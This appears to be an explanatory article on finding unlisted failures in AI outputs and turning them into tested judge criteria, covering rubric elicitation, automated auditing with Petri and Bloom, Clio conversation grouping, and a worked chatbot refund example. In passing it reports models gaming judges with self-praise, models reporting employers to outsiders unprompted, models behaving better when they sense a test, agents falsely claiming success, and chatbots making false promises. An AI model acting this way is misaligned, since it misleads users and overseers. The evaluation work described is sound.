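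3. Group similar notes. "Says the parcel will arrive on Friday without checking" and "claims the shirt is in stock without looking it up" could both go under unchecked facts.
4. Turn each group that the judge should watch for into a criterion.
5. Have people label new examples, and measure how often the judge applies the criterion correctly.

Social scientists do something similar in grounded theory, where they derive categories from interviews or field notes instead of choosing the categories in advance.

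Some groups don't need a criterion. *Taxi* (2026), a system that groups the steps of AI agents, describes agents that kept trying to use a tool, failed and gave up. The tool had never been installed, so the remedy was to fix the agents' environment. *OmicsBench* (2026), a test of agents on biological data, grouped failures automatically, then set aside three groups because they contained no failures by the agents.

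The notes also help to estimate how much the readers haven't seen yet. If n is the number of conversations and f₁ the number of problem types that occurred in exactly one of them, the Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the next conversation has a new type of problem:

$$P(\text{new type}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

With six such types in 200 conversations, the chance is about 3%. At that rate, a chatbot that has 10,000 conversations a day would produce about 300 a day whose main problem is new to the readers. The estimate works only if each conversation is assigned one main problem. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) includes a prompt of this form, with instructions to name one primary failure in a session, back it with quotations and list any others separately.

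Reading 200 conversations at three minutes each takes ten hours. Rare failures may still not appear in those 200, and the estimate leaves out problems that the readers saw but didn't recognise.

A language model can do much of the reading. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026) tested AutoTraceGT, a program that derives failure categories from records of agents' work, against lists that experts had made by reading about 500 records for each of three benchmarks. The program's categories covered at least 70% of the experts' failure modes on every benchmark, and 90.9% on WebShop, a test of online shopping. The program also found failures that fit none of the experts' categories. For example, some agents announced a change of plan and never carried it out. This failure lay between planning and acting, but each of the experts' categories covered only one part of the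 agent, such as planning.

The program missed up to 30% of the failure modes that people found, and people missed some that the program found, which is a good reason to use both.

### Criteria from the differences between answers

New failures can also appear while a developer trains a model on a judge's scores. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) cites models that learned to praise their own answers with lines such as "The following advice is the most relevant". The judge often scored these answers as if the praise were true. A fixed rubric is unlikely to include a criterion against this.

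Their method, OnlineRubrics, adds criteria during training. Every question starts with its own list of weighted yes/no criteria written by people. A new criterion comes about as follows:

1. The model in training writes eight answers to the question, and an earlier version of it writes eight more.
2. OpenAI's o3-mini gets the answers in pairs, together with the existing rubric, and lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover.
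3. It turns the useful differences into criteria and gives each a weight. The prompt forbids criteria that aren't based on one of the two answers.
4. A further step removes duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
5. GPT-4.1-mini scores the answers on the old and new criteria together, and the model trains on the result.

For example, one rubric gives nine points to an answer that names the limewater test for carbon dioxide, even if the answer adds an irrelevant remark about solubility. When o3-mini compares an answer that includes the remark with one that doesn't, it can generate a criterion that penalizes irrelevant detail.

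Rezaei and colleagues also derive a limit on how far a missing criterion can mislead training. Let g_U be the average direction in which training would change the model if the rubric were complete, and g_R the direction with the actual rubric. The weights of the missing criteria are w_I, and π_θ is the model's probability of writing an answer. Then

$$\|g_U - g_R\| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|^2}\;\times\;\sum |w_I|$$

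The square root depends on the model, not the rubric, so adding missing criteria shrinks the limit proportionally. This assumes that the existing criteria are all correct. A mistaken new criterion would add its own error.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B in several ways. AlpacaEval's win rate is the share of questions on which a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer. The next column shows that rate adjusted for length. The last column gives the score on a separate set of questions with fixed, human-written criteria.

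| Criteria used in training | AlpacaEval win rate | Adjusted for length | Score on fixed human rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 30.0% | 28.2% | 55.4 |
| Human-written only | 46.4% | 28.0% | 61.0 |
| Plus the same general criteria for every question | 44.4% | 30.3% | 59.4 |
| Plus criteria from single answers | 48.1% | 29.4% | 62.9 |
| Plus criteria from pairs, compared with the original model | 54.0% | 31.5% | 62.7 |
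| Plus criteria from pairs, compared with the previous step | 55.0% | 30.4% | 63.2 |

Pairwise criteria raised the win rate by about eight points over human-written criteria alone, but by only two to four points after adjustment for length. Training on the human-written criteria alone raised the win rate by 16 points but did not raise the length-adjusted rate, so the trained model's answers may have won largely because they were longer.

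The new criteria added about two points on the stable human rubrics, which are the fairest comparison. Criteria from single answers did almost as well there, so the advantage of comparing pairs is clearer on AlpacaEval. None of these figures measures how many unlisted failures the new criteria caught. *DR Tulu* (2025) also uses evolving rubrics, to train an assistant that searches the web and cites what it finds.

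A method that compares two answers can miss a failure that both share. If the current model and the earlier one both falsely promise the same refund, there is no difference to turn into a criterion.

*CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also derives criteria from contrasts, but starts from pairs of answers in which the better one is already labelled. A model first picks the qualities that matter for the question and assesses each answer on them, quoting the relevant passages as evidence. A second step condenses the differences into a short rubric. The researchers keep the rubric only if a judge using it picks the answer labelled better. They trained a small model on 3,000 such examples to write rubrics for new pairs.

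In one case, a user wanted an executive summary of a company's website. The first answer was a single complete paragraph. The second was long, full of headings, and broke off mid-sentence. Without a rubric, the judge preferred the second for its depth. The generated rubric required a complete summary and no unrequested headings, and the judge then chose the first.

Over three benchmarks, the judge picked the better answer 76.4% of the time without a rubric, 79.0% with rubrics that a model had learned to write in one step, and 85.8% with rubrics from the contrast method. Listing the differences before writing the criteria therefore improved accuracy more than adding a one-step rubric did. More criteria don't necessarily help. When the researchers randomly deleted criteria from generated rubrics and retrained a judge, its accuracy fell by at most 0.42 percentage points.

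The check against known preferences keeps out useless criteria, but if the raters liked flattery, it would also keep out a criterion against flattery.

### One model probing another

Revised rubrics still depend on the outputs a system happens to produce. Automated auditing creates new situations to see how a model behaves in them. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool for this, and an audit goes like this:

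1. A researcher writes a short instruction that describes a scenario. In one example, the user believes that their doctor is poisoning them through an intravenous drip.
2. An auditor model plays the user over many turns. It also invents the tools and documents that the scenario needs, and it can go back to an earlier point and try another approach.
3. A judge model quotes the important passages from the transcript, then scores it on 36 qualities. They include specific ones, such as deceiving the user, and broad ones, such as whether the transcript needs attention.
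4. The researcher reads the transcripts with the most worrying scores and refines the instructions.

The broad scores let the judge flag a failure that has no specific criterion. In the first release, Anthropic ran 111 instructions on 14 models. Some models tried to report their simulated employer to outsiders, even when the supposed offence was explicitly harmless, such as pouring clean water into the sea. After reading the transcripts, the researchers guessed four causes and tested each by changing the scenarios. Models were more likely to report wrongdoing when they worked autonomously and when the organisation's leaders were involved.

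Anthropic used Petri to rebuild an evaluation in about 15 minutes, when the original had taken more than an afternoon. But people still have to think of the scenarios, because models at the time were poor at inventing realistic ones from scratch. Petri will therefore find an unlisted failure only if somebody's scenario comes close to it. Anthropic also reports that when the same judge scored the same transcripts twice, the scores typically correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, and it recommends reading a sample of the transcripts by hand.

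The model may also realise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, rewrote the old ones to be more plausible, and used a classifier to flag unrealistic messages for the auditor to redo. On Claude models, the rewritten scenarios and the classifier together cut signs of this awareness by a median of 47%. Petri 3.0 has an add-on for running tests inside the software that surrounds the model in real use. Anthropic released it and handed Petri to the nonprofit Meridian Labs at the same time, in May 2026 according to *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026).

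Petri 3.0 also includes Bloom, a tool for measuring how often a known behaviour occurs. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) starts with a description of the behaviour. One model works out what the behaviour involves and invents scenarios, another acts them out with the model under test, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. The version documented in Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* also generates the judge's rubric from the description.

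Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared their labels with scores from 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 matched them best, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, though with so few transcripts the true value could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 0.9. The transcripts covered 12 behaviours, so each had only three or four, too few to show whether Claude Opus 4.1 scores every behaviour well.

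In a second test, the researchers gave ten copies of a model hidden instructions to behave oddly in some way. Bloom's scores separated nine of them from the ordinary model. The tenth was told to promote itself, but the ordinary model promoted itself about as much. This is good evidence that Bloom can measure a behaviour once somebody has described it. But Bloom had the description in all ten cases, so the test doesn't show that it could have found the odd behaviour by itself.

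### Grouping real conversations

No auditor can act out everything that real users do. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to find patterns in its users' conversations without having staff read them:

1. A model summarises an aspect of each conversation, such as what the user wants, and leaves out private details.
2. A program converts the summaries into numerical representations and groups similar ones.
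3. A model gives each group a title and a description, and arranges the groups into broader categories.
4. The system removes groups that are too small or whose descriptions still contain private information.
5. Analysts browse a map of the remaining groups and look more closely at any that seem odd.

Anthropic used this method to find a network of automated accounts that used Claude to write spam for search engines. A judge that scores one conversation at a time could easily miss such a network, because each request may look like an ordinary writing task. Analysing 100,000 conversations with this method cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each.

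To test how well Clio sorts conversations by topic, the researchers generated 19,476 conversations with known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. But sorting by topic would probably put the false refund promises in a large group about returns, together with hundreds of correct replies, and nothing would set them apart. To find them, the developer would need to group conversations by what went wrong. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) partly does this. It used Clio on 249,834 conversations and recorded 17 aspects of each, including four about friction between the user and the model, but a customer who believes a false promise shows no friction.

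Removing small groups protects users, but it also removes rare failures. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information can leak from Clio's results, gives a minimum group size of 50 conversations as an example. With that minimum, a failure that occurs less than once in 2,000 conversations would never appear as its own group in a sample of 100,000. A larger sample would help, and so would letting company staff read the small groups under strict privacy rules.

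Later systems apply the idea to agents. *TraceDance* (2026) sorts 20,000 real agent sessions by field and task, and builds tests from failures such as reporting complete success when part of a job had failed. *Hodoscope* (2026) looks for actions that are much more common in one group of agents than in another, without starting from a list of misbehaviours. This should work well for a failure that first appears in a new version, but it would miss one that is equally common in every group.

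Measuring how well any of these systems finds failures is hard, because it would require a complete list of failures to compare with. *CALLIOPE* (2026), which groups conversations without numerical representations, tests its groups by having a model pick out a summary that belongs to a different group. A good result means the groups are coherent, but they may still be of no interest.

### Shared blind spots

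All the automated methods use a language model to look for failures in a language model, and the two may make the same mistakes. For example, all five judges in the Rwandan study missed demographic bias, and other judges overrated weaker models, especially those from their own provider.

Anthropic reported a milder potential bias of this kind in Petri. As a judge, GPT-5 gave three OpenAI models lower scores for misaligned behaviour than the other judges did, while its scores for other companies' models were closer to theirs. The other judges may have been too harsh on the OpenAI models, and there were no human labels to show which scores were right.

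One approach is to use models from several companies. Petri 2.0 has auditors from two developers and judges from three. Variety helps among the auditors, which act out the scenarios, as well as among the judges. In one of Bloom's tests, a model had a hidden instruction to become more and more peppy. Its score differed from the ordinary model's by about one point on a ten-point scale when GPT-5 was the auditor, but by about six with other auditors. An evaluation that used only GPT-5 as the auditor would have nearly missed the behaviour.

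Averaging the judges' scores can lose this advantage. If two judges give a transcript a 2 for misaligned behaviour and the third gives it a 9, the mean is 4.3, and a researcher who reads only transcripts above 7 will skip it. Reading the transcripts on which the judges disagree most is a better way to find new failures. Anthropic makes the related point that some randomness in a judge's scores is useful in exploratory work, because it makes the judge less likely to consistently underrate a whole group of transcripts.

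But different companies train on much of the same text, and the Rwandan judges came from three companies. People are a more independent check. If people and a model search the same records separately, the overlap between their lists gives a rough idea of what both have missed. Suppose people find 20 types of failure, the model finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. If the two searches are independent, the total is about

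$$\frac{20 \times 15}{12} = 25$$

Together they have found 23, so about two remain to be found. Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations in the same way. They catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many in a second catch are marked. In practice the searches aren't independent, because some failures are obvious to everyone and others are hard for anyone to spot. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low, so 25 is closer to a minimum.

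User reports can reveal failures that neither search would find, since a customer may know that the parcel never arrived or that the advice didn't work. They can also come from any conversation, not only those in a sample. But people rarely complain about flattery or about mistakes they never notice. Reports are best for finding failures that hurt the user soon and visibly, and reading random conversations is better for the rest.

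### What a new rubric does to old scores

Every new criterion makes it harder to compare scores over time. Suppose a developer had ten criteria in March and added two for newly found failures in June. The judge reports the share of criteria that an average reply meets:

| | Old rubric, 10 criteria | New rubric, 12 criteria |
|---|---|---|
| March version of the chatbot | 90% | 78% |
| June version of the chatbot | 91% | 84% |

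The chatbot improved between March and June, by one point on the old rubric and six on the new one. A report that gave only March's 90% on the old rubric and June's 84% on the new one would wrongly suggest that it had become worse. The developer can get March's score on the new rubric, 78%, only by saving the March replies and having the same judge score them again. Claude 4.1 Opus cost about $0.12 per response in Rwanda, and at that rate rescoring 10,000 replies would cost about $1,200. If privacy rules required the developer to delete the March conversations, it could not compare the two months on the new rubric.

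The old human labels also need updating. They show how well the judge applied the first ten criteria, but nobody had labelled the replies for the other two.

Rezaei and colleagues avoided the problem by changing only the rubrics used in training. They kept the human-written rubrics in their evaluation unchanged, so scores from different points in training are comparable. However, the evaluation can't measure progress on the new criteria.

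Saved transcripts aren't enough when an automated audit adds scenarios, because each new scenario requires a new conversation with the model. Anthropic warns that Petri's scores are mainly useful for comparing models with each other, because the averages depend on how many scenarios could bring out a behaviour at all. Expanding the set from 111 scenarios to 181 can therefore change a model's score even if the model is the same. Comparing it with an older model then means running the older one on all 181, which is impossible if the provider has withdrawn it.

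Making a scenario more realistic can lower the rate of misbehavior an evaluation finds, even if the models are no safer. When Anthropic made its scenarios more realistic, several models took fewer drastic actions that nobody had requested. Judging from the transcripts, the models probably overlooked the opportunities to misbehave because these now came later and among more ordinary material.

### From a complaint to a tested criterion

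A customer complains that the shop's chatbot promised her a refund for headphones she had already opened. The judge had given the reply a score of 5. A reviewer checks the whole conversation against the refund policy and confirms that the promise was false.

The reviewer then has to find out whether this was a one-off. The shop has two people independently read 200 random conversations about refunds. They find 12 false promises, or 6%. Some concern discounts or free replacements, so a criterion about opened headphones would be too narrow. They write: "The reply must not promise a refund, discount or replacement that the attached policy doesn't grant. Offering to pass the request on to staff is allowed." From then on, the judge's prompt includes the policy.

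Twelve failures are too few to test the criterion, so they search older conversations for phrases such as "money back" and find another 48. The other 188 conversations in the sample serve as acceptable examples. They set aside 40 of the 60 failures and 150 of the acceptable conversations for a final test, and use the rest to improve the prompt.

At first the judge catches 11 of the 20 failures the reviewers are working with. Most of those it misses are worded "you should get your money back" instead of "we will refund you". The reviewers add this wording to the prompt as an example of a promise, and the judge then catches 18. That figure is too favourable, because they changed the prompt to fit these cases. On the conversations they had set aside, the judge catches 34 of 40 failures, a sensitivity of 85% with a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 93%. It passes 144 of the 150 acceptable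 conversations, a specificity of 96%. Sensitivity may be lower for promises in unusual wording, since a search for set phrases wouldn't have found those.

Finally, the judge applies the criterion to 600 further refund conversations from the current chatbot and 600 saved ones from the previous version. It flags 53 of the current ones and 30 of the older ones. With the correction for the judge's error rates, the shares of false promises are

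$$\frac{0.0883 + 0.96 - 1}{0.85 + 0.96 - 1} \approx 6.0\% \qquad \frac{0.05 + 0.96 - 1}{0.85 + 0.96 - 1} \approx 1.2\%$$

The 6.0% matches what the reviewers found by reading. The true rate behind the 1.2% could be zero, because nearly all of those 30 flags may be false alarms. The difference of almost five points is more reliable, although sampling error alone puts it between about one and eight points. Relying on it also requires assuming that the judge makes the same mistakes on both versions.

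So the update probably made the problem worse. The shop reports the score for the new criterion separately and gives the chatbot the refund policy. In the 200 conversations, the reviewers also noted several replies that guaranteed delivery by a certain day, and they look into those next.
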